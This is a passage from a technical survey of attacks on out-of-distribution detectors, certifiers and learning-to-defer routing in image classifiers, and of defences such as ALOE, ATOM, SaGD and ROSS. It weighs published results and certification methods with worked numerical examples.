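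Hardening the models often improved their decisions on either familiar or novel images but worsened them on the other kind. Kopetzki and colleagues trained models on attacked images and then checked them with randomized smoothing. This method runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority decision, and calculates how far the image could change without altering that decision. At the lowest noise level, ordinary PriorNet gave a correct and certified decision on 83.2% of familiar images but only 3.7% of novel ones. After training against attacks on the entropy, the figures were 1.1% and 99.2%. The hardened detector classed 98.4% of familiar images as novel even without an attack, with a certificate that small changes to the image would not correct the mistake.

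Training on random noise gave a better balance. At the same noise level, PostNet made correct, certified decisions for 63.3% of familiar images and 93.4% of novel ones, which still left more than a third of the familiar images without one.

### Sending cases to an expert of the attacker's choice

A learning-to-defer system can have several fallbacks. Its routing function sends each case to whichever agent, the model or one of several experts, scores highest for that case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested two attacks on this function. The untargeted attack sends a case to any unsuitable agent, while the targeted attack sends it to a particular one. They suggest a financial motive for the targeted attack, since a specialist paid per case might collude with the attacker to receive more cases. An attacker could also use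 it to overload an expert.

The main test paired a model that was 61.0% accurate on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts. The attacker's changes did not affect the experts' answers, so any loss of accuracy came from the routing. The untargeted attack cut the whole system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%.

Montreuil and colleagues report accuracy rather than workload, but their figures for the targeted attack allow an estimate of how many cases moved. Suppose the attack sends a share s of the images to the target, which answers them with its usual accuracy, and the rest keep the system's normal 72.8%. Then

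accuracy under attack = s · (target's accuracy) + (1 − s) · 72.8%

| Target of the attack | Target's own accuracy | System's accuracy under attack | Estimated share redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 61.0% | 61.1% | 99% |
| Expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 97% |
| Expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 99% |
| Expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 89% |

The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the attacker could send nearly all the work to any one expert. If that expert were a person, work would pile up and answers would be delayed, which would be a problem even if every answer were excellent.

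Montreuil and colleagues also propose a defence, SARD, which trains the routing function to withstand changes of up to 8/255. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 67.0%, but keeps it at 64.8% when the attacker targets the weak third expert and at 49.8% under the untargeted attack. This is a large improvement, though they trained and tested SARD with the same family of attack, PGD. Some images may also be redirected even when accuracy stays high. When the attacker targets expert 1, SARD's accuracy is 62.4%, but the same formula, starting from 67.0%, implies that about a third of the images were still redirected. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites follow-up work on attacks against systems that train the model and the routing function together.

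### Planting the trigger during training

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an attack that corrupts the model during training, whereas the attacks so far leave the trained model unchanged. A small mark added to an input later then makes the system abstain. The attack targets a certifier, a tool that tries to prove that no change to an input within a budget ε could alter the model's label for it. The system acts on the label if the certifier finds a proof and abstains otherwise. A certifier doesn't check whether an input is novel, but like an out-of-distribution detector, it determines when the system uses the fallback.

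The certifiers in these tests calculate a lower and an upper bound for each logit over all permitted changes to the input. Suppose the logit for "stop sign" must lie between 4.1 and 6.0, and no other logit can exceed 3.2. The label can't change, so the certifier accepts it. If another class's upper bound were 4.5, the certifier would abstain, even though the model labels the original image "stop sign". The bounds are conservative, so the certifier may abstain when no successful attack exists.

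The mark was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner of the image. The attacker links it to abstention by adding a few marked images to the training data, each with a random label. The model can't learn a consistent label for marked images, so no logit stands far above the others and the certifier fails to find a proof. One poisoned image for every hundred clean ones was enough. Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to add the mark to an image, without using gradients or queries.

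Lorenz and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table shows the share of images the certifier could certify under each of three training methods. "Provable" training optimizes the certifier's bounds directly. The budget was 0.02 for digits and 0.005 for signs.

| Images and training method | Clean images, poisoned model | Marked images, normal model | Marked images, poisoned model |
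|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Digits, adversarial | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Digits, provable | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Signs, ordinary | 38.4% | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| Signs, adversarial | 56.4% | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Signs, provable | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |

A poisoned digit model with ordinary training would abstain on about 84% of marked images but look normal in tests on clean ones. The sign model with ordinary training scored eight percentage points lower on clean images after poisoning, but its owner would notice the drop only by comparing the model with an unpoisoned version.

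The paper's abstract links poisoning 1% of the data to a drop in certified robustness of up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, the drop is that large only when the attacker controls the whole training process, as a dishonest supplier might. Poisoning alone lowered certified robustness by at most 77 points in the main digit tests, about 85 in a separate run, and at most 46 on traffic signs.

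The supplier's attack penalizes the model during training whenever the certifier could still certify a marked image. The version that produced the 95-point fall also trained the model to label marked images correctly. The model labelled 98.6% of marked digits correctly, but the certifier could certify none of them at a budget of 0.05. Even an operator who checked the model's accuracy on marked images would therefore have missed the attack.

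Poisoning failed to force abstentions with provable training and a budget of 0.05, where the certifier still certified 93.6% of marked digits. But across the five budgets tested, the provably trained models labelled only 8.8% of marked digits correctly on average, about as good as guessing. The certificates showed only that the labels were stable, so the system would have acted on wrong labels instead of abstaining.

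Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences against hidden triggers. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised certification of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean ones. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class, and Trojan Network Detection looks for unusually large changes in the logits of particular classes. Neither found anything, because the attack uses random labels, which don't favour any class. A defence better suited to this attack might still work.

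### What forced abstentions cost

Lorenz and colleagues give two equations for the effect on the whole system. Let a be the abstention rate, the share of all inputs that go to the fallback. If u is the average quality of a decision, the system's quality is

u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback

If c is the cost of a decision in time or money, the average cost is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

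The model runs on every input, even when the system abstains. By the first equation, if the model is right 95% of the time and a simple backup rule is right 70% of the time, raising the abstention rate a from 5% to 96% lowers the system's accuracy from about 94% to 71%. A human reviewer may be more accurate than the model. Forced abstentions then improve the decisions, and the harm is the added cost.

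Suppose the model takes 0.01 seconds per input, and a human review takes 60 seconds for each input on which the model abstains. With an abstention rate of 5%, the average time per input is 0.01 + 0.05 × 60 = 3.01 seconds. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports a 96% abstention rate for an attack on an industrial maintenance monitor, which would raise the average to about 57.6 seconds. For 10,000 inputs a day, the reviewers' daily work would rise from about 8 hours to 160.

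An attacker doesn't need to control all the traffic to cause trouble. If the normal abstention rate is a₀, and the attacker alters a share q of the inputs and triggers the fallback on a share f of those, then

a = (1 − q) · a₀ + q · f

Suppose a service receives 1,000 inputs an hour and normally sends 50 to a single reviewer, who can handle 60. With f at 96%, altering 11 inputs an hour fills the reviewer's spare time, and altering more makes the queue grow. If the attacker alters 100, the reviewer receives 141 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 81 each hour. The cost equation gives an average of about 8.5 seconds per input, which doesn't reflect this backlog. As *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out, when experts have limited capacity, the cost of deferring a case depends on the current state of the system.

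### Why researchers study evasion more

In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues found no earlier work on triggering a certifier's fallback, and Montreuil and colleagues describe their 2025 study as the first on attacks against learning-to-defer systems. Researchers have probably neglected these attacks partly because they often count abstention on an attacked input as a success, since some detectors are also meant to catch attacks on the label.

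Some theoretical work builds the same assumption into its definitions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) counts an abstention as an error only if the attacker did not corrupt that input. Under this rule, an attacker could alter every familiar input and make the system abstain on all of them without causing an error. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that when an attacker can insert inputs into a stream of length T, the expected total of mistakes and abstention errors must grow at least in proportion to √T in the worst case. Lorenz and colleagues instead want a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

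The harm from triggering the fallback is also harder to measure in a laboratory than the harm from evasion. Researchers can count the wrong decisions that successful evasion attacks produce, but the harm from an abstention depends on staffing, delays and what happens to the person or machine waiting for an answer. Image datasets don't include this information.

### Is a forced abstention harmless?

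A safe fallback may limit the harm of a triggering attack to some wasted time, because the system does not act on a wrong prediction. A widespread attack is also conspicuous, as *ConfGuard* argues. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) partly supports this view with a model of people who manipulate their data to get a favourable decision. In that model, a decision-maker who chooses optimally when to abstain never does worse than one who can't abstain. But that decision-maker anticipates how people will respond, while a detector threshold chosen on clean data does not account for someone who wants the detector to abstain.

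The reply also holds only if waiting or refusing does no harm. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that sends uncertified software to human reviewers. An attacker could put the trigger in a code library that many apps use, and the resulting queue would delay all their updates. Stopping a car may be safe on an empty road but hazardous in traffic, and outsiders have already made driverless cars stop. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how a dishonest institution could make its model artificially uncertain about chosen groups and use that uncertainty as an excuse to turn them away. In that case the system's owner is responsible, but people refused because of an outsider's attack would be harmed just as much.

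An operator who notices the attack still doesn't know which abstentions were unnecessary. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue but also make evasion easier, as in the earlier linear example. An attacker could therefore trigger the fallback to pressure the operator into accepting inputs that the detector would otherwise have stopped. None of these experiments tested this combination of triggering and evasion.

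Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. For the service with 10,000 inputs a day and one-minute reviews, that means about 167 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with roughly one person before the attack.

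## Detectors built to resist attack, and how well they were tested

Researchers have tried to harden detectors in two ways. Some retrain the model on attacked images so that small changes to an input change its score less. Others keep the trained model unchanged and change how the detector computes a score from it. Both approaches improve the published results under attack, but some of those results probably overstate the protection because the attacks did not target the hardened detector's own score.

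### Training on attacked images

Outlier Exposure trains on unrelated images as well as familiar ones, but small changes to novel images still defeat it. Chen and colleagues designed ALOE to fix this weakness by attacking the training images. During training, PGD alters each familiar image to make the model's label as wrong as possible, and the model learns to label the altered image correctly. PGD also alters each unrelated image, or outlier, to push the model's probabilities away from an even spread, and the model learns to restore it. Training therefore looks for the weights θ that minimize

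E_familiar[ max over δ of −log F_θ(x + δ)_y ] + λ · E_outliers[ max over δ of H(u, F_θ(x + δ)) ]

F_θ gives the model's class probabilities, y is the correct label, u is the uniform distribution over all classes, H is the cross-entropy between u and the model's probabilities, and λ is 0.5. The first term also protects against triggering, because if the correct label keeps a high probability under every permitted change, the softmax score stays high too.

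Chen and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 with the softmax score. The attack altered both familiar and novel images by at most 1/255.

| Training | Familiar images | Outliers | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unaltered | none | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | unaltered | unaltered | 98.5% | 25.1% |
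| Adversarial training | attacked | none | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training with outliers | attacked | unaltered | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| ALOE | attacked | attacked | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Attacking the familiar images accounts for most of the improvement, and attacking the outliers adds another 13 points. ALOE's FPR95 still rose from 5.5% to 54.0% under this very small attack. Adding ODIN's temperature scaling and input perturbation reduced FPR95 under attack to 41.6%, but part of that gain may be because the attack used the plain softmax probabilities and did not account for either ODIN step.

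The results also depend heavily on the data and the budget. ALOE's AUROC fell only from 99.8% to 99.0% on traffic signs, but from 83.7% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, its AUROC was 75.5% and its FPR95 was 82.5%. Chen and colleagues did not test ALOE at 8/255, the budget used in most later work.

### Choosing harder outliers

Most images in a large outlier collection look nothing like the familiar classes, so the model learns little from them. In *ATOM*, the same researchers select the outliers that the current model finds difficult. ATOM gives the classifier one extra class, "outlier", and uses the probability of this class to detect novel inputs. Before each pass through the training data, it

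1. draws 400,000 images at random from the outlier collection,
2. sorts them by the probability the model gives to "outlier", lowest first,
3. skips a fixed share at the start of the list, and
4. trains on the next 100,000, attacking half of each batch with PGD.

The list starts with the images that the model scores as most familiar. Some of these web images are near-duplicates of CIFAR photographs, and training the model to reject them would do harm. ATOM therefore skips the first 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and the first 200,000 for CIFAR-100.

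The tests used the three attacks on novel images described earlier. The table gives the share of novel images that each version accepted.

| Familiar data and training | Unaltered | Corruptions | Small changes | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacked outliers, no mining | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, mining, no attacked outliers | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |
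| CIFAR-100, full ATOM | 32.3% | 93.2% | 38.7% | 93.4% |

Mining alone does not help against PGD, but it halves the evasion rate when training also includes attacked outliers. On CIFAR-100, the black-box corruption attack still succeeds 93% of the time, so ATOM might do little to protect a classifier with a hundred classes from a patient attacker who can't see inside the model. The familiar images were unaltered in both training and testing, so these results don't measure resistance to triggering.

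Chen and colleagues also analyse mining in a simplified setting where the familiar inputs form a round cloud in d dimensions and γ measures the gap around it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning a robust detector without outliers takes a number of familiar examples proportional to d/γ², which falls to d/γ⁴ with mined outliers. However, the number of outliers needed in the general result grows with exp(Cγ⁴) for some constant C. In their example γ is d^(1/8), so for images with 3,072 values γ⁴ is about 55, and even with C equal to 1 the guarantee would require around 10²⁴ outliers. Far fewer are enough if the outliers surround the familiar cloud evenly, but a collection scraped from the web is unlikely to do that. The measured results are much better evidence for mining than this guarantee.

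### Defending against both attacks

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD, which trains a separate discriminator, similar to OpenGAN's, on attacked versions of both familiar images and outliers. ATD still needs a collection of outliers, while RODEO and AROS, two defences from 2024, create their own. RODEO uses a text-to-image generator to produce outliers close to the familiar classes. AROS samples artificial outliers from sparse regions of the model's feature space, and trains the model so that its features return to a stable point after a small disturbance.

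SaGD, the method in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, uses no outliers. The network projects each image into two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, where images of the same class should cluster tightly. It trains on familiar images altered by Jitter, an attack on the label that adds random noise to its own objective. Adversarial training tends to produce a *sharp* solution, in which a slight change to the model's weights greatly increases its errors. To counter this, each SaGD update first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then applies the gradient computed there to the original weights. The detector uses a nearest-neighbour score.

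SaGD's developers retested ATOM and ATD alongside their own method. The table combines those tests with the earlier ones, all on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Outliers in training | Images altered in the test | Budget | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE with ODIN | 80 Million Tiny Images | both kinds | 1/255 | 4.5% | 41.6% |
| ATOM, original test | 80 Million Tiny Images | novel only | 8/255 | 1.7% | 20.6% |
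| ATOM, retested | Food-101 | both kinds | 8/255 | 23.6% | 66.1% |
| ATD | Food-101 | both kinds | 8/255 | 27.5% | 57.0% |
| SaGD | none | both kinds | 8/255 | 22.5% | 28.7% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they don't all come from the same test. Even without an attack, ATOM accepted 1.7% of novel images in its original test and 23.6% in the retest, which used a different outlier collection (photographs of food) and different novel datasets. A developer choosing between these defences would have to test them on the same data. SaGD has a large lead in the last three rows, which share a test, but it's doubtful that the attacks were strong enough to support that lead.

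### How hidden gradients make a defence look strong

PGD fails when the gradient gives it no useful direction, even if a successful change exists. In the earlier linear example, the threshold is 2.0, and an attacker can raise a novel input's score from 1.4 to 2.36. Suppose the developer now rounds every score down to a whole number. A slight change to the image leaves the rounded score at 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. In a test, the attack would always fail. But an attacker who uses the gradient of the original score can still raise it to 2.36, which rounds down to 2, and the detector accepts the image.

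Researchers call gradients like these masked or obfuscated. Randomness can mask a gradient by changing it from one step to the next. A probability very close to 1 can also mask it, because the probability hardly responds to the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, circumvented defences of this type by designing attacks that work around the masking. A defence therefore needs an adaptive test that targets its whole scoring procedure.

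Published results sometimes show that an attack was weak. A competent attack on the detector's score should never make the detector perform better than it does on clean images, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

SaGD fails this check on CIFAR-100. Four of the five attacks slightly raised its AUROC, from 87.3% to as much as 88.2%, and also improved its FPR95. One of those four, FAB, left ATD's AUROC at 82.90% and its FPR95 at 63.04%, exactly the same as without an attack, so it apparently had no effect on ATD's scores. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and SaGD's developers do not say that they redirected the attacks at the distance score.

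The training probably gives some protection. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, SaGD's AUROC fell only from 95.8% to 94.7%, while the same network with a nearest-neighbour score, but without adversarial training or the sharpness step, fell from 96.1% to 72.0%. SaGD's developers also ran stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, including one with 1,000 steps and AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, and FPR95 rose only to 32.2%. But if these attacks also targeted the label, which is the wrong target for testing a detector, the extra steps would not make up for that.

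SaGD's performance also depends on the attack used in training. When its developers replaced Jitter with PGD, AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 and novel images fell from 95.8% to 60.3%. PGD is the most common training attack, so this result is surprisingly bad and a reason to want an independent replication.

### ROSS: scoring 25 noisy copies

ROSS, from *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, hardens an existing detector without retraining the model. It builds on the idea that random noise changes a novel image's score more than a familiar one's. ROSS works with any base score S, and computes its own score as follows:

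1. Make 25 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about three times the 8/255 attack budget.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, S_med.
4. Find how far each score is from S_med, ignoring the sign, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation, σ_med, which is small when the copies' scores agree.
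5. Compare S_med with a gate, S₉₅, set so that 95% of held-out familiar images have a median above it. Only images above the gate receive a bonus for stability.

The final score is

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

with λ = 0.05. The medians limit the effect of a few extreme copies. The gate deals with images that look so unlike the training data that every copy gets a low score. Those scores are stable, but the image is still novel and should not receive a bonus.

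Suppose the gate is 0.90 and, to keep the numbers short, ROSS makes only five copies. A familiar image's copies score 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. The median is 0.95 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so

S_ROSS = 0.90 + 0.05 × (1 + 0.05/0.01) = 1.20

The copies of a novel image score 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The median is again 0.95, but the median absolute deviation is 0.04, and the final score is about 1.01. With a threshold of 1.10, the detector accepts the familiar image and rejects the novel one. The median alone could not separate them.

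ROSS adds its bonus only to images already above the gate, S₉₅, so the bonus can change a decision only when the threshold τ is higher than the gate. If an operator sets τ equal to S₉₅, the natural choice for accepting 95% of familiar inputs, ROSS makes exactly the same decisions as the plain median score. In the CIFAR-10 tests with GEN, a base score computed from the spread of the class probabilities, ROSS had an FPR95 of 45.8%, compared with 53.8% for the median alone. The test threshold must therefore have been above the gate in at least some runs, and an operator who used the gate as the threshold would not see this improvement.

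The idea that novel images are less stable also fails on other data. When the developers used stability alone as the score, AUROC was 70.5% on CIFAR-10, but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. An AUROC below 50% means the novel images were usually more stable. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ROSS with GEN performed almost identically to the median alone, so nearly all of its performance there came from the smoothing.

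### ROSS under both attacks

ROSS's developers measured triggering and evasion separately, using 40 steps of PGD for each. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six novel datasets. The table also includes fDBD, a detector that estimates how far an image is from the boundaries between classes, and PRO, a 2025 method that alters each input to lower its score before deciding whether it is out-of-distribution.

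| Detector | Triggering, 4/255 | Evasion, 4/255 | Triggering, 8/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.73% | 25.06% | 27.89% | 3.76% |
| Energy | 51.22% | 22.85% | 20.79% | 3.24% |
| GEN | 52.36% | 24.07% | 26.04% | 3.51% |
| ODIN | 50.43% | 25.85% | 24.81% | 5.62% |
| fDBD | 58.89% | 43.52% | 35.54% | 17.86% |
| PRO with GEN | 71.85% | 41.28% | 55.99% | 10.54% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.38% | 47.59% | 54.11% | 19.62% |
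| ROSS with softmax | 69.71% | 69.98% | 52.29% | 52.65% |
| ROSS with energy | 71.48% | 69.96% | 56.99% | 51.17% |
| ROSS with GEN | 71.95% | 71.62% | 56.85% | 54.32% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.34% | 74.58% | 59.10% | 58.81% |

ROSS improves every base score against both attacks. Nearly all of its advantage over PRO is against evasion. At 8/255, ROSS with fDBD beats PRO with fDBD by 39 points under evasion but by only 5 under triggering. At 2/255, PRO with fDBD is slightly better under triggering (82.65% versus 80.98%).

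The FPR95 figures are much less encouraging.

| Detector | Triggering, 4/255 | Evasion, 4/255 | Triggering, 8/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 82.87% | 96.00% | 97.25% | 99.64% |
| PRO with fDBD | 73.79% | 93.38% | 92.13% | 99.50% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 64.47% | 60.51% | 84.39% | 81.99% |

The evasion columns give true evasion rates. At 8/255, the best version of ROSS still accepts about four in five altered novel images. The triggering columns instead give the share of unaltered novel images that would get through if the operator loosened the threshold until the detector again accepted 95% of the attacked familiar ones. At 8/255 that share is 84%, so loosening the threshold this way would practically disable the detector. None of the figures gives the false-trigger rate at the original threshold.

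Detection was harder on CIFAR-100. At a perturbation size of 8/255, ROSS with fDBD had an AUROC of 42.6% under triggering attacks and 44.7% under evasion attacks, both worse than chance. The developers did not report attacks on ImageNet.

### Why ODIN and PRO protect one side more

ODIN raises scores and PRO lowers them. Neither was designed to resist attacks, but each happens to give some protection against one attack.

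PRO lowers images' scores and relies on novel images losing more than familiar ones. A triggering attack has already pushed a familiar image's score nearly as low as it can go, so PRO probably can't lower it much further. The scores of unaltered novel images still fall, which restores some of the gap. In an evasion attack, PRO has to undo an increase that the attacker produced with a much larger budget than PRO's. ODIN raises scores instead, so the pattern is reversed. A successful evasion attack leaves little room to raise a novel image's score further, but ODIN can still raise the scores of unaltered familiar images.

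The CIFAR-100 results at 4/255 fit this explanation. ODIN had a higher AUROC than the softmax score under evasion (31.36% versus 21.83%) but a lower one under triggering (27.76% versus 32.40%). (The paper's discussion swaps ODIN's two figures, but the figures in its table support its argument.) PRO raised fDBD's AUROC under triggering from 32.94% to 38.82% and lowered it under evasion from 30.40% to 28.38%. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10. ODIN differs from the softmax score by less than two points under either attack at 4/255, and PRO helps against both attacks, though at 8/255 it helps far more against triggering.

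An operator who uses either method to stop one attack may therefore make the other attack easier. ROSS avoids this because its noise has no preferred direction.

### What the attacks on ROSS left out

In the main tests, the attacker follows the gradient of the base score on the image itself, ignoring ROSS's noisy copies, medians and bonus. The results therefore show how well ROSS withstands attacks designed against fDBD or GEN, but not how well it withstands attacks designed against ROSS itself. PRO's figures have the same limitation.

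ROSS's developers argue that the base score gives the attacker the clearest gradient, and that their method resists gradient attacks because it doesn't use gradients. The second argument is weak, because whether an attacker can compute a gradient depends on the scoring function, not on how the defender evaluates it. Fresh noise makes ROSS's gradient unreliable from one step to the next, and the median responds only to the copy with the middle score. Both make successful changes to the input harder to find, but don't eliminate them.

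The usual adaptive attack on a randomized defence is *expectation over transformation*. At each step, the attacker makes many noisy copies and averages their gradients:

g = (1/m) · Σ ∇S(x + δ + nᵢ), for i = 1, …, m

Each nᵢ is a random sample of noise. The average points towards a change that works for most copies, not just for the clean image. The developers ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with five copies and a budget of 4/255, and found it weaker than ordinary PGD. AUROC was about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They cite Gao and colleagues (2022) to argue that averaging helps only when the noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of at least 0.5.

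This test is better evidence about the attack than about ROSS. The adaptive attacker could also have used the ordinary PGD changes, so a good adaptive search should have done at least as much damage. A weaker result means the search missed changes already known to work. The developers don't report how many gradients they averaged, how triggering and evasion differed, or what happened at 8/255 with all 25 copies. They also report that none of the black-box attacks they tried reliably degraded the score within 8/255, but they don't name the attacks or give figures.

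A more convincing test would start from the PGD result and improve it by averaging over many more copies and replacing the median with a smooth substitute. Until someone runs such a test, the published AUROCs are best read as upper limits on ROSS's performance under attack. ROSS's developers suggest that adversarially trained defences such as ALOE or ATOM may still be better against stronger attacks.

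### What the protection costs

Retraining takes a lot of computation. At a budget of 1/255, ALOE adds two outliers for every familiar image and takes two PGD steps on every training image before each update, so each update needs about nine times as much computation as ordinary training on the familiar images alone. A budget of 8/255 would call for nine steps and about 30 times as much computation. SaGD adds a second gradient computation to every update, and ATOM scores 400,000 candidate outliers before every pass through the data. An organisation that uses someone else's model may not be able to retrain it at all.

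ALOE also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images, while ROSS leaves the classifier unchanged. With ALOE, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10, from 99.3% to 98.9% on traffic signs, and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100.

ROSS runs the model 25 times for each input. When its developers timed it on 100 small images, the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because a graphics processor with spare capacity can handle the copies in parallel. On a busy server, or with a model large enough to fill the processor, the 25 copies could take up to 25 times as long. Five copies gave almost the same results under attack, with AUROC changing by less than one point for GEN, so most operators would have little reason to use 25.

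The largest drawback of ROSS is probably that it detects ordinary novel inputs less well, because more noise blurs the image along with the attacker's changes. The table gives the share of novel CIFAR-10 test images that ROSS with GEN accepted at four noise levels.

| Noise | Unaltered | Evasion, 4/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32.2% | 84.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% | 71.1% | 85.4% |
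| 0.1 | 45.8% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 82.1% | 83.7% | 83.9% |

At the developers' chosen setting of 0.1, the detector misses 14 more of every 100 unaltered novel images than at 0.025, though they call the loss on clean inputs minimal. A setting of 0.05 looks better for an operator worried about evasion, since the detector then misses fewer novel images without an attack and at 8/255, and almost the same number at 4/255. The 0.1 setting does better on AUROC under evasion at 8/255, at 54.3% to 43.9%, and on FPR95 under triggering.

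Whether even 0.05 is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the novel inputs by up to 8/255. Raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.05 lets through 3.9 percentage points more of the unaltered inputs and 10.3 points fewer of the altered ones, so it reduces the total only if

10.3 · q > 3.9 · (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 27%. At 4/255, it must exceed about 22%. An operator who expects attackers to alter fewer of the novel inputs than this would miss more of them with the stronger setting than with the weaker one, unless the altered inputs are much more harmful than the rest.

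## What mathematical proofs guarantee and what they rule out

Certificates for out-of-distribution detectors usually bound how far any attack within the budget can move the score. Most cover only evasion, and much of the theory of abstention doesn't count a forced abstention as an error.

### Carrying a range through the network

The most common method is *interval bound propagation*. It replaces each input value with the range of values that the attacker could give it, then works out the highest and lowest possible output of each layer in turn:

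upper = σ(W⁺ · upper_previous + W⁻ · lower_previous + b)

lower = σ(W⁺ · lower_previous + W⁻ · upper_previous + b)

W⁺ holds the layer's positive weights, W⁻ its negative weights, and b its constants. The activation function σ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A tiny network receives the input x = (0.5, 0.5), with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1. It computes h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and then a single logit, 1.5h − 0.5.

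1. Each input value can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The highest possible h is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2.
3. The logit therefore lies between 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2 and 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7.
4. With two classes, a logit of 0.7 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67. The other class can reach at most 0.55.

If the detector accepts only inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9, which requires a logit of about 2.2, no change within the budget can get this input accepted.

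The bound is exact here, since the input (0.6, 0.4) reaches it, but larger networks usually have looser bounds because overestimates grow from layer to layer. Suppose the network also computes h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁), and the logit is 1.5(h + h₂) − 0.5. Each unit can reach 0.8, so the method gives a maximum logit of 1.9 and a confidence of 0.87. But the two units need different inputs to reach 0.8. Within the budget, their sum is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1.2, so the true maximum is a logit of 1.3 and a confidence of 0.79. With a threshold of 0.8, every attack would fail, but this method couldn't prove it.

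### GOOD: training a network to have useful bounds

An ordinary deep network has bounds so loose that they prove nothing. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore made the bound part of training. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), trains the network to label familiar images correctly and to keep the upper bound on its confidence low around each outlier. It bounds the difference between every pair of logits, so that

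highest confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

where D_kl is the upper bound on z_k − z_l. The outliers were 50 million small web images.

The table gives the *guaranteed AUROC*, calculated by assigning every novel image the highest confidence its bound allows. The true AUROC under the strongest possible evasion attack can't be lower than this. The accuracy in brackets is for an ordinary model with the same architecture.

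| Familiar data | Budget ε | Accuracy | Guaranteed AUROC, by type of novel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.7% (99.4%) | clothing 78.0%, letters 3.3%, CIFAR-10 99.4%, noise 100% |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 96.3% (95.5%) | CIFAR-100 97.3%, CIFAR-10 98.1%, classrooms 98.9%, noise 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% (90.1%) | CIFAR-100 42.3%, house numbers 38.0%, classrooms 55.2%, noise 95.3% |

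GOOD hardly affects accuracy when the architecture stays the same, but its bounds are useful only for fairly shallow networks. These are less accurate than a standard deeper network, which reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10.

GOOD is also worse than Outlier Exposure at detecting unaltered novel images. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 85.6%, compared with 92.4% for Outlier Exposure, although an attack cut Outlier Exposure's AUROC to 11.0%. This version of GOOD applies the bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each training batch. Applying it to all of them raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images to 70.0%, because some of the web images used as outliers showed CIFAR-10 objects.

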